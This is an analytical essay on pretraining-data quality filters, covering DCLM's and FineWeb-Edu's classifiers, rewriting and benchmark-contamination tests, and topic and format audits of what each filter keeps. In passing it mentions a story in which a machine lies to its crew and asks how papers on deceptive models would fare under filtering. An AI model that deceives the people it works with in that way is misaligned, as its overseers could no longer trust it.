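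In the model card *OpenHermes-7B*, teknium says he removed "As an AI" examples, refusals and disclaimers from the first version of OpenHermes, which had 242,000 entries. For version 2.5, the one DCLM used, he describes the filtering only as extensive. The 2.5 card shows a model introducing itself as a conscious, superintelligent AI, but this is a demonstration of the finished model following instructions to be one, not evidence about the training examples. It is therefore uncertain how often an assistant describes itself as an AI in OpenHermes 2.5.

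The effect on web pages has to be inferred from how the classifier works. The DCLM pool was crawled before 2023, when chatbot prose was still rare online, so the second pile would contain almost none of it. If teknium also removed the self-descriptions from version 2.5, phrases such as "as an AI" would be scarce in both piles and have little effect on a page's score. If he left many in, those phrases would be typical of the first pile and have strongly positive numbers.

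Even then, the averaging would limit the effect. A 1,000-word story has about 2,000 features. If ten of them had a value of 10 each, far above the rest, they would raise the page's average by only 0.05. The other 1,990 features would determine whether the story passed the filter, and they depend on how the AI character talks. A story in which a machine explains photosynthesis to a child shares most of its vocabulary with OpenHermes, while one in which a machine lies to its crew in terse dialogue, between paragraphs about corridors and airlocks, shares much less.

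The effect could be larger for developers who run the same classifier on newer crawls, which contain a lot of text written by chatbots. A filter trained on GPT-4's answers would probably rank much of that text highly, whether or not the chatbot identifies itself as an AI.

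## What the classifiers respond to: theory and rewriting tests

DCLM's classifier learned to tell instruction answers and Reddit explanations from ordinary web pages, so a page's score depends both on how closely it resembles those answers and on how common similar pages are on the ordinary web. The pages it picks may therefore not be the ones most like the answers. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) worked out the consequences in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* and checked them by training models. Other teams have tested the classifiers more directly, by rewriting pages in a new style or hiding exam questions among them and comparing the scores.

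### Why the classifier ranks pages by a ratio

Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of pages from the good set and the ordinary web, then draws one page, x, at random. Let p_HQ(x) be the probability of getting that page from the good set (HQ stands for "high quality") and p_LQ(x) the probability of getting it from the ordinary web. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from the good set is

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

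An ideal classifier would output exactly this number. Dividing the top and bottom by p_LQ(x) gives

s(x) = r / (r + 1), where r = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x)

The score always rises with r, so ranking pages by score gives the same order as ranking them by r. Making one pile larger than the other would change the scores but not the order.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose the web has only three kinds of page:

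| Kind of page | Share of good set | Share of ordinary web | Ratio r | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked maths solutions | 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Everyday advice | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.75 |
| Everything else | 30% | 79% | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The classifier ranks maths first because the web has so little of it. Advice is six times as common as maths in the good set, so a filter that ranked pages by how typical they were of that set would rank advice first.

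The filtered corpus won't have the same mix as the good set either. A filter that keeps the top 21% of this web keeps all the maths and all the advice, which gives 20 pages of advice for every page of maths, compared with six in the good set. A filter that keeps the top 1% keeps only maths. Both filters drop everything in the last row, though those pages make up 30% of the good set.

The derivation should describe the general behaviour of DCLM's fastText classifier, which was trained on the same task. But the classifier is far from ideal, and at best it estimates this ratio for a page's vocabulary.

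The derivation doesn't apply to FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier was trained to predict Llama's ratings, not to distinguish between two sets of pages. An ideal version would output the average rating Llama gives to pages like x, however common such pages are. If the amount of news on the web doubled and both teams retrained their classifiers, DCLM's scores for news would fall, while FineWeb-Edu's would stay about the same.

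### Training on the filtered text

Nait Saada and colleagues used RedPajama-V2, a large web collection, for ordinary web text and built classifiers from five good sets. One combined OpenHermes and ELI5, as DCLM does. The others were OpenOrca (3 million instruction examples), KnowledgePile (a million knowledge-heavy documents), a collection of mathematical web pages, and about 2,250 questions from ARC-Easy, the easier level of the ARC science test. The classifiers used sentence embeddings instead of fastText, so the results apply more to this type of filter in general than to DCLM's.

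For each good set, the team trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller top slices of the web text. Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the slices shrank. When the good set was the mathematical pages, accuracy dipped at the strictest settings, probably because the selection had become too specialised.

The team then measured how well each model predicted the good set. If the filter worked by finding text like the good set, stricter filtering should have steadily improved these predictions. This happened only when ARC-Easy was the good set. With the other four, the models' loss (a measure of prediction error) fell at first and then rose as the filter tightened. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text, even though those models did better on the science questions.

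To explain the curve, the team divided KnowledgePile into ten bands by classifier score. As the filter tightened, models got steadily better at predicting the top band and sharply worse at predicting the bottom band, whose documents most resemble ordinary web pages. The classifier was in effect filtering its own good set, much as the filters in the example dropped the table's last row.

This hidden filtering seems to help with the tests. Extra training on KnowledgePile's top band improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, but the same amount of extra training on KnowledgePile as a whole did not. The team also tried CRISP, which samples web pages so that the mix matches the good set. With OpenOrca as the good set, CRISP's models predicted OpenOrca better than the classifier's models did, but answered fewer science questions correctly.

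Another experiment compared filtered text with the good set used to train the filter. The team took the 20% of web text that most resembled OpenOrca as a new good set. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. The team then trained a second classifier on the set, and a model trained on that classifier's top 1% reached 53.8%. The paper concludes that filtered text can beat the good set itself. But an earlier filter had already selected the good set from the web, so the experiment mainly shows that a second, much stricter round of filtering helped. It doesn't show whether filtered web pages would beat an equally large supply of carefully written text.

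Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering is useful mainly for removing bad data at scale, and much less for finding a small golden subset. The filtered text clearly became less like most of the good sets, which supports their view that filtering doesn't work by imitating those sets. I would be more careful with the word "noise" in their title, because a page gets a low score when it is more typical of the web than of the good set. That is true of spam and garbled text, but also of a competent football report.

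One of their own experiments also supports this. They argue that a model trained on cleaner text should do better even on dirty text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by scrambling the words in some documents, but it didn't hold for classifier scores. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on that top 5%, perhaps because the middle bands are more varied. So the scores don't behave like a scale from dirty to clean, and the paper suggests they are closer to a measure of style or subject.

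### Length, news and stray symbols

A classifier can use any difference between its good and ordinary training examples, including unintended ones. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that their OpenOrca classifier gave short pages higher scores. Choosing different OpenOrca documents didn't remove this bias. It went away only when the team made the ordinary examples match the good ones in length.

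*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) points out that a page's length can affect its score from DCLM's filter, even though fastText averages over the page. In training, fastText adds an end marker to every document and learns a value for it, as it does for any word. One marker makes up 2% of the average on a page with 50 features and almost nothing on a page with 5,000. The marker can therefore raise or lower the scores of very short pages, depending on whether it became associated with the positive or negative training examples.

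The ratio also explains why a replica of DCLM's classifier rejected the well-written news articles. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* includes one of them, a round-up of companies' donations during the COVID-19 pandemic, which was at the very bottom of the ranking.

The top-ranked page, with a probability of 100%, was nonsense that looked like computer code. OpenHermes contains much more code and mathematics than the cleaned web pages do. The paper suggests that fastText learned to associate symbols with the good set but is too simple to detect whether they make sense together. This is a single extreme case, from a paper that proposes a rival filter.

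### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much a page's style affects its educational-value score. They had a large language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages as Wikipedia articles. Their prompt told the model to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from NVIDIA.

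FineWeb-Edu's mean score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. The scores from NVIDIA's two classifiers rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59.

An average rise of 0.3 on a five-point scale was enough to move many pages over the cutoff. The paper's abstract says that the FineWeb-Edu classifier would reverse its decision on about 7% of pages, but the body says that it admitted 6% and gives "over 7%" for one of the NVIDIA models. I use 6% because the body reports each classifier separately. In Hugging Face's held-out sample, the classifier accepted only about 7.5% of pages, so admitting another 6% would nearly double the number accepted.

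The paper prints three examples:

| Page | Original score | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom activity on binary code | 4.17 | 4.15 |
| Review of a cup of chocolate tea | 0.52 | 2.76 |
| Blog post inviting readers to reply to a haiku | −0.04 | 1.79 |

The tea review is the most revealing example because a reader learns the same things about tea from both versions, but only the rewritten one clears FineWeb-Edu's cutoff, a raw score of about 2.5. The original reviewer says "I" throughout and describes plucking chocolate chips out of the filter and steeping the tea three times. In the rewritten version, "a user" prepares the tea, under a heading about the "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea". The haiku post also lost its "I" and gained two headings, but its poem stayed the same apart from a comma, and the page still fell well short of the cutoff.

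The experiment can't show whether the classifier penalises the first person, because rewriting also changed the headings, tone, sentence structure and order of the material all at once. A higher score for a tidier page may also be correct, since the rubric explicitly rewards coherence and a clear style.

The rewriting wasn't perfectly faithful either, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge. The new version of the binary-code page ends by recommending it to educators, which goes a little beyond the original. If the model often added such remarks, some of the average rise in score would come from new content. However, the tea review's score rose by more than two points without any such addition.

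In a second test, the researchers used another classifier to sort FineWeb pages into 26 subject areas and took 20,000 pages from each. Rewriting raised the average score in all 26. In "Books and Literature", about three-quarters of the rewritten pages scored close to or above the median original page. Scores also differed by subject before rewriting, with science among the highest, so the quality classifier responds to what a page is about as well as to how it is written.

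Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could exploit this weakness by publishing propaganda in an encyclopedic style. Even when no one does this, the filter favours people who already write in that style.

### Human ratings of the same pages

The small classifier learned from Llama's scores, so the problem could have started with Llama. To check, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students in a language-processing course to rate 100 pages with FineWeb-Edu's rubric. Three students rated each page. Their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer model than the one Hugging Face used.

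This is the only one of these tests that makes a direct comparison with human judgement, but it doesn't show how much higher than people Llama scores typical web pages. The researchers took the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting and chose a sample spread evenly across Llama's scores. High scores were therefore far more common than in a random sample, where Llama gives only 2% of pages a 4 or 5. Human raters can only match or lower a score of 5, so a sample with many high scores would probably show a gap even if Llama's scores were inconsistent but not too high on average.

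A constant gap also wouldn't change which pages the filter keeps, provided the team adjusted the cutoff to match. If humans scored every page 0.77 points lower than Llama, the pages would stay in the same order. The filter could keep different pages if humans and Llama ranked them differently, but an average difference doesn't show whether they do.

### Whether the style itself is useful

A preference for encyclopedic style looks like a flaw if the aim is to find educational content. The corpus builders' actual aim was to train better models, and style may matter for that too. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each, using web pages that a small language model had rewritten in various formats. The rewritten text made up half of the training data, and unaltered pages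 with an educational-value score of 4 or 5 made up the other half. The scores below are averages over 12 benchmarks:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb pages scoring 0 or 1 | 8.83 |
| FineWeb pages scoring 4 or 5 | 11.82 |
| Half rewritten in Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| DCLM | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten as questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems | 15.31 |

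The first two rows show that the educational-value score separates more useful text from less useful text, at least for these tests. But rewriting high-scoring pages in Wikipedia style added another 1.3 points, and turning them into questions and answers added 2.8. So by the corpus builders' own standard, a classifier may be right to give the Wikipedia version of a page a higher score.

Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking a match with the benchmarks' format for general data quality. Their structured formats (maths problems, tables, tutorials and FAQs) improved scores on factual knowledge and reading comprehension, but all of them did worse than DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA, the two tests of everyday common sense.

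A high educational-value score doesn't guarantee useful training text either. *It's All Training* (2026) reports the FineWeb-Edu classifier's scores for 100 documents from each of six English collections. Plain FineWeb averaged 1.21, close to the figure in the rewriting test. SYNTH had the highest average. It is a synthetic collection in which each document consists of a query, some reasoning and an answer. But a model that Niklaus and colleagues trained on SYNTH scored 10.03, lower than the model trained on high-scoring FineWeb pages. The short training run may have put SYNTH at a disadvantage, but the result shows that the classifier's ranking of collections can differ from how well they work as training data.

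### Exam questions hidden among web pages

If the filters favour text in the format of the benchmarks, they should also favour the benchmarks themselves. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French and English models, by mixing 35 benchmark questions into 99,965 FineWeb pages. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school maths word problems) and ten from GPQA (difficult science questions). Each document they added contained one question, any answer choices and the solution. They then ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers.

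DCLM's classifier ranked all 25 MMLU and GSM8K questions in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked them high, though less consistently. The team's own classifier didn't noticeably raise their rank.

This matters because copies of benchmark questions appear on the web. If a filter keeps the top 5% of pages, including every leaked question, the questions' share of the corpus rises twentyfold. At DCLM's cutoff of 10%, it would rise tenfold. A model could then do well on MMLU partly because its training data included the answers.

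Godey and colleagues found some signs of this in OLMo 2, whose training data includes DCLM. They found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in that data, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. These figures are rough because some matches are generic phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" Filtering also wasn't the only change between the two versions, so it may not explain the whole increase. They also traced much of MMLU's electrical engineering section to a single educational website included in DCLM.

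The test is limited as evidence about style because exam questions differ from most web pages in subject as well as format, and either difference could explain a high rank. However, the MMLU sample included three questions from the "moral scenarios" section, which describes everyday behaviour in the first person and asks whether it was wrong. DCLM's classifier placed them in the top 5%, even though they have little in common with a physics lesson except that they are quiz questions with answers. Three questions are very few, but they fit the idea that a quiz format can raise the rank of content that the filter might otherwise reject.

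The Gaperon classifier shows that a different definition of quality gives a different ranking. The Gaperon team used Llama 3.1 70B to label half a million French and English pages as low, medium or high quality, based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. The prompt didn't mention schools or answers to instructions. Like Hugging Face, the team then trained a small model to predict these labels.

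In an early comparison of 1.5-billion-parameter models, the top 10% of English pages by this measure and FineWeb-Edu gave the two best results on a set of five tests. The finished Gaperon models did worse than many competitors on benchmarks, particularly MMLU and HellaSwag. But when a language model judged how well they continued ordinary passages, the versions trained mostly on the filtered web pages tended to be rated above the others. The team changed other things besides the filter, so neither result can be attributed to the classifier alone. Still, a corpus builder who cares about fluent writing might reasonably accept lower benchmark scores.

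### From scores to survival rates

Rewriting a personal account as a detached description can raise its educational-value score by more than two points, enough to get it into the corpus. This gives some support to the earlier example of a robot story and an encyclopedia article about it. An AI-risk argument would probably also score higher as an encyclopedia entry than as a reply to another blogger. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't test DCLM's classifier, but the ratio suggests that rewriting the same argument as an answer to a question would raise its score there.

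None of this gives a survival rate for stories or essays. The effect of a 0.3-point rise depends on a genre's starting scores. If most short stories score around 0.5, almost none will reach the cutoff even with the rise. If most essays score around 2.3, the same rise would get most of them in. The 26 subject areas don't show how each genre scores, because a category such as "Books and Literature" can include both a novel and a study guide to it.

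The ratio has the same limitation for DCLM. If stories make up 2% of the good set and 1% of the web, their average ratio is 2, and if those shares are reversed, it is 0.5. We can't determine from the theory which is closer to the truth, and even with the correct average we couldn't work out how many individual stories score in the top tenth. That requires labeling web pages by genre and counting them before and after filtering.

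## Auditing a filtered corpus by topic and format

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) made this kind of count for both filters in *Organize the Web*. They built WebOrganizer, a pair of classifiers that label each web page by topic and format, and ran it on 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text. They then compared the mix of topics and formats in the whole pool with the mix in what each filter would keep.

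### The categories

WebOrganizer has 24 topics, such as health, politics, and science and technology. Its 24 formats describe a page's style, purpose and origin, and include academic writing, news articles, tutorials and product pages. The WebOrganizer paper, for example, would count as science and technology by topic and academic writing by format.

A page's format shouldn't affect its topic. The literature topic is only for pages about literature, such as criticism, and about neighbouring subjects like linguistics and philosophy, so a short story about a first date belongs under social life. The robot story from the earlier example would probably count as science and technology, and the encyclopedia article about the story as literature.

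Editorials, magazine profiles, essays and memoirs by professional writers all count as "nonfiction writing", not news. Newspaper interviews count as audio transcripts, and recipes count as tutorials. A "knowledge article" is neutral in style and comes from a reputable source or a moderated site such as Wikipedia.

The team drafted the categories after looking at existing web directories. They then had Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a very large model, sort sample pages, and they revised the definitions of categories it confused. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because models couldn't reliably tell them apart. The categories therefore partly reflect what a language model can distinguish from a page's text and URL.

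Running such a large model on the whole pool would have taken too much compute, so Wettig and colleagues, like Hugging Face, trained small models to imitate it. They trained two copies of a 140-million-parameter embedding model, one to classify topics and the other formats. They trained each copy first on a million pages labelled by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then on 80,000 pages labelled by the 405-billion-parameter one. The classifiers can process 8,192 tokens, 16 times as many as FineWeb-Edu's, so their labels can reflect more than the opening of a long page.

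On test pages, the topic classifier agreed with the large Llama 93.5% of the time and the format classifier 91.8%. Agreement was 87.1% for the worst topic and 80.5% for the worst format. These figures cover only pages where Llama was at least 75% confident in one category, which was 86% of pages for topic and 79% for format. Agreement is presumably lower on the remaining pages, which are more ambiguous. Listing the categories and examples in a different order also changed 2% to 3% of Llama's confident labels.

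### Why clustering misses formats

A cheaper way to divide up a corpus is k-means clustering, which needs no definitions or labels. It sorts pages into a fixed number of groups by their embeddings, placing each page in the group whose average is nearest. Wettig and colleagues sorted the pool into 24 clusters and compared these with their own categories, using normalised mutual information:

NMI(A; B) = 2 × I(A; B) / (H(A) + H(B))

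H measures how uncertain a label is, and I measures how much one label reduces the uncertainty about the other. A value of 0 means the two labels are unrelated, and 1 means each determines the other. The clusters scored 0.46 against topics but only 0.13 against formats. Using 576 clusters changed these scores by no more than 0.03, so the low format score wasn't due to having too few clusters. Topics and formats scored about 0.10 against each other, so they capture mostly separate information.

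This is likely because embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about. A tutorial on pruning roses, a news report about a rose show and a poem about a rose garden probably end up close together because all three are about roses. An audit based on clusters could show that a filter favours science over sport, but it would mostly miss a preference for tutorials over news.

A classifier can be trained to extract some information about a page's format from its embedding, but short inputs make this harder. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) reports on a small classifier that uses stored embeddings of a page's first 512 tokens. Its accuracy was 7.5% lower overall than that of a larger model that uses the text itself, and 17.4% lower on document format.

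### From shares to survival rates

Wettig and colleagues scored every page in the pool with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and with DCLM's. For each classifier, they took the highest-scoring pages until they had 30 billion tokens. Both selections came from the same pool and were the same size, so any difference between them comes from the classifiers.

The paper gives each category's share of the text before and after filtering. Dividing the second share by the first gives the amplification factor, and the retention rate follows from it:

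retention rate = (30 billion × share after) / (200 billion × share before) = 15% × amplification factor

Knowledge articles make up 3.6% of the pool (7.2 billion tokens) and 15.2% of FineWeb-Edu's selection (about 4.6 billion tokens), an amplification factor of 4.2. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 63% of the knowledge-article text. DCLM keeps about 29% of it, and knowledge articles make up 6.9% of DCLM's selection, an amplification factor of 1.9.

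News articles fall from 9.0% of the pool to 6.7% of the text kept by FineWeb-Edu's filter and 3.9% of the text kept by DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps about 11% of news text, and DCLM's keeps 6.5%.

A category with a factor of 1 keeps its share of the corpus but loses 85% of its text. Even a category that doubles its share loses 70%. The largest possible factor is about 6.7, which means the filter keeps all of the category's text.

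### How the filters change the topics

The retention rates in this table and the next are calculated from the paper's rounded shares, so they are approximate.

| Topic | Share of pool | Share after FineWeb-Edu's filter | Share after DCLM's filter | Kept by FineWeb-Edu's | Kept by DCLM's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% | 58% | 31% |
| History | 2.3% | 9.0% | 3.2% | 59% | 21% |
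| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% | 33% | 18% |
| Education and jobs | 5.5% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 24% | 10% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 16% | 24% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 3% | 16% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 3% | 8% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter changes the subject matter more. Science and technology, health, and history together make up 13% of the pool but 39% of what the filter selects, while entertainment and sport almost disappear, as expected from a rubric about school curricula.

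Politics is the largest topic in DCLM's selection, and DCLM's filter keeps entertainment text at about the average rate. The filter amplifies software development by a factor of 2.2, compared with 1.6 for FineWeb-Edu's. This stronger amplification is consistent with the large amount of code in OpenHermes.

The filter trained on explanations cuts "education and jobs", a topic that covers teaching methods, training courses and academic life. An explanation of photosynthesis counts as science instead.

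### How the filters change the formats

| Format | Share of pool | Share after FineWeb-Edu's filter | Share after DCLM's filter | Kept by FineWeb-Edu's | Kept by DCLM's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 63% | 29% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 54% | 27% |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% | 31% | 25% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 28% | 21% |
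| Audio transcripts | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 10% | 31% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 11% | 6.5% |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3% | 10% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 5% | 4% |

Both filters remove about 95% of product pages, the second most common format in the pool. Both favour reference articles, academic writing, essays and tutorials. In this table, the filters differ most on transcripts of interviews, talks and podcasts, which pass DCLM's filter three times as often as FineWeb-Edu's. They also differ greatly on fiction and online discussion.

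More than half of academic writing gets through FineWeb-Edu's filter. This helps explain why the model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted research papers so well, despite the rubric's grade-school standard.

DCLM's row for news supports the earlier suspicion that its filter penalises journalism. The filter keeps even less of the press releases and other news from organisations, about 3%. It keeps about 10% of text labelled as spam or ads, a higher rate than for news, which is more evidence that the scores don't rank text from dirty to clean. However, the spam label also covers pages with no apparent purpose.

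Cutting news may be reasonable by the corpus builders' standard. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on up to 100 billion tokens of one kind of web text. The model trained on news did poorly on standard tests, while the models trained on instructions, on descriptions and on opinion were among the best. But the model trained on the natural mix beat every model trained on one kind of text, so the weak result for news alone doesn't show that removing news improves a corpus.

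Both filters amplify nonfiction writing, a format that includes magazine essays arguing that AI is dangerous, and cut news, which includes newspaper reports on the same argument. If pages about AI follow this general pattern, the filtered corpora contain more sustained argument about AI, relative to news coverage, than the web does.

### Copying only the category shares

A filter changes both the mix of categories and the choice of pages within each one. To separate the two effects, Wettig and colleagues built training sets that copied a filter's topic and format shares but filled each category with random pages. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each set and averaged its scores on nine tests. They also measured perplexity on pages held out from the unfiltered pool:

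| Training text | Average score | Share of the filter's gain | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages from the pool | 51.6% | – | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu's selection | 54.2% | 100% | 14.7 |
| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's proportions | 53.8% | 84% | 12.9 |
| DCLM's selection | 55.1% | 100% | 14.0 |
| Random pages in DCLM's proportions | 52.8% | 35% | 12.5 |

Random pages with the same mix of topics and formats as FineWeb-Edu did almost as well as the pages its classifier had chosen. The same substitution for DCLM lost about two-thirds of the gain from filtering, so DCLM's benefit must come mostly from differences between pages within each category. Its classifier may favor better explanations, narrower subjects or a style closer to that of the tests.

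DCLM's retention rate for a genre is therefore a poor guide to which examples the filter keeps. It keeps about a quarter of nonfiction writing, but that quarter is unlikely to be a representative sample of essays. An essay that explains a concept to a beginner probably has a much better chance of being kept than one that continues a quarrel with another writer.

Despite the 84%, the perplexity column suggests that FineWeb-Edu's filter is selective within each category. Copying the category shares raised perplexity from 12.1 to 12.9, while the filter itself raised it to 14.7, so less than a third of the change came from the mix of categories. The classifier's choices within categories made the training text much less like the ordinary web, though they barely changed the average test score. Those choices could still affect a model's dispositions.

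The percentages are also rough because they are shares of small gains, 2.6 points for FineWeb-Edu and 3.5 for DCLM. Copying FineWeb-Edu's topics alone recovered 29% of its gain and copying its formats alone recovered 33%, but copying both recovered 84%, more than the two combined. Topic and format may reinforce each other, but ordinary variation between training runs could produce some of the difference.

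### Choosing the mix separately

Corpus builders can change the mix that a filter produces. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixes of topics, and another 512 on different mixes of formats, to predict which proportions would give the best results on MMLU and HellaSwag. The best mix for MMLU was 26% science and technology, more than six times that topic's share of the pool. The best mix for HellaSwag was only 2% science and technology, but a fifth of the mix was tutorials.

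The team then chose a compromise between the two and used each filter to pick the best pages within each category. This raised the average score from 54.2% to 56.2% with FineWeb-Edu's filter, and from 55.1% to 56.1% with DCLM's. On HellaSwag, FineWeb-Edu's selection had scored 56.0%, below the 57.5% for random pages, and the new mix raised this to 62.5%. Part of the educational classifier's apparent weakness therefore came from a shortage of certain kinds of page.

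*Olmo 3* later used WebOrganizer to rank pages by quality within each topic, but did not divide the pages by format. This method can stop a quality filter from disproportionately removing pages about sport or entertainment, but it doesn't stop the filter from scoring a science tutorial higher than a news report about science.

### The released corpora

The audit tested the two classifiers, not the released corpora. It kept 15% of the pool, while DCLM keeps 10% and FineWeb-Edu a little under 9%, so typical retention rates in those corpora must be lower. Their amplification factors may also be higher or lower, because a stricter cutoff can increase a favoured category's share further or reduce it if another category scores even higher.

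The pools also differ because FineWeb has its own cleaning rules. The match is closer for DCLM, but Wettig and colleagues left out a step that removes sites such as Wikipedia and GitHub. That step is meant to let corpus builders add those sites separately. Omitting it could matter especially for knowledge articles.

Li and colleagues, the makers of CuraWeb, examined the released corpora directly, using 50 million documents from each and 26 subject areas. FineWeb-Edu's three largest areas made up 48.2% of its documents. They also calculated entropy, which is highest when every area has the same share:

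| Corpus | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of equally common areas |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.442 | 21.7 |
| DCLM | 4.308 | 19.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.733 | 13.3 |

The last column is 2 raised to the power of the entropy. By this measure, FineWeb-Edu covers a much narrower range of subjects than the web, while DCLM is almost as varied. Across 105 finer areas, DCLM was slightly more varied than Common Crawl. This agrees with WebOrganizer about topics, but it would be misleading as a complete description of DCLM. Subject areas barely reflect changes in format, since a corpus can lose most of its news and product pages and still cover nearly every subject.

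The figures also can't be applied to other educational filters. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2026) applied FineWeb-Edu's rubric to Romanian pages, with a different language model as the grader, and counted the results with WebOrganizer's categories. Food and dining made up similar shares of the unfiltered Romanian and English text, but filtering raised that share in Romanian and lowered it in English. The same rubric therefore doesn't guarantee the same mix of topics, though the difference could come from either the pages or the graders.

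### One label per page, and none for AI

WebOrganizer gives each page only its most prominent topic and format, so a blog post that contains a short story, or an essay that turns into a tutorial, gets only one format. Wettig and colleagues suggest allowing several labels, and some other systems do. Myntti and colleagues used a scheme from linguistics with nine main kinds of text and 25 subtypes, in which a page can belong to several kinds or to none. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a 24-trillion-token collection with 12 kinds of label, including WebOrganizer's formats, and allows a second choice for each. Extra labels would make mixed pages easier to find, but they wouldn't show which part of a page led a filter to keep it.

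The bigger limitation for text about AI is that WebOrganizer has no AI topic. A paper on deceptive models would probably be classified as science and technology, an article on AI regulation as politics, and a philosopher's essay on machine minds as literature. Within science and technology, writing about AI is grouped with writing about botany and bridge design, and the retention rate for AI text could be well above or below the topic's average.

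The published shares show how the filters treat scientific pages and academic pages separately, but not how they treat pages that are both, let alone papers about AI. Multiplying the factors for topic and format doesn't solve this, because the result can be impossible. FineWeb-Edu's filter amplifies science and technology by a factor of 3.8 and academic writing by 3.6, which multiply to almost 14 for scientific papers, but even keeping every such paper would give a factor of only 6.7.

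## Fiction and first-person narrative after filtering

WebOrganizer has a label for creative writing but none for AI. Creative writing makes up 1.9% of the pool that Wettig and colleagues audited. FineWeb-Edu's filter lowers that share to 1.3%, while DCLM's raises it to 5.4%. Each filter keeps 15% of the text overall, but FineWeb-Edu's keeps about 10% of the creative writing and DCLM's keeps about 43%.

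The table also includes other categories in which characters or personal experience are common. The retention rates are again calculated from rounded shares, so they are rough for the smallest categories.

| Category | Share of pool | Share after FineWeb-Edu's filter | Share after DCLM's filter | Kept by FineWeb-Edu's | Kept by DCLM's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing (format) | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 10% | 43% |
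| Personal blogs (format) | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 11% | 17% |
| User reviews (format) | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2% | 9–10% |
| Personal "about" pages (format) | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2–3% | 5% |
| Literature (topic) | 4.9% | 5.9% | 7.7% | 18% | 24% |
| Entertainment (topic) | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 3% | 16% |
| Games (topic) | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% | 3% | 23% |
| Social life (topic) | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% | 4% | 14% |

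Of the 24 formats, creative writing gains the second most from DCLM's filter, after question-and-answer forums. This is surprising because the filter removes most news, and a short story looks no more like an answer to a question than a news article does.

The creative writing and role-play in OpenHermes are a likely reason that DCLM's classifier favors fiction. The classifier ranks pages by how common similar text is in its positive examples relative to the web pool, where fiction is rare. If stories and news each made up 3% of the positive examples, stories would have a ratio of about 1.6 and news about 0.3, because news is nearly five times as common in the pool. The 3% is hypothetical, and the explanation depends on how much fiction OpenHermes actually contains.

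FineWeb-Edu's filter also keeps more fiction than its rubric would suggest, since creative writing survives at about two-thirds of the average rate. Fables, folk tales and poems that schools teach probably account for some of this.

Both rates are for a label that covers poems and song lyrics as well as short stories and chapters of novels. Myntti and colleagues list about 20 billion tokens of lyrics and poems in a web collection, or 0.7% of the roughly 2.8 trillion tokens in its nine main kinds of text. If the audited pool has a similar share, a third or more of its creative writing is verse. The label also misses some fiction, such as stories on pages that count as personal blogs.

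### Stories and writing about stories

The literature topic is meant for writing about literature, not fiction itself. FineWeb-Edu's filter raises the share of literature and lowers the share of creative writing. The filter seems to score writing about fiction higher than fiction itself, as one would expect from a rubric that rewards pages for introducing concepts.

In practice, the labels don't always match their definitions. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, ran WebOrganizer's classifiers on Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens. One passage they print under the literature topic is a story whose narrator stands frozen in a café with an empty cup while a man screams, so the literature topic in the audit probably contains some fiction too.

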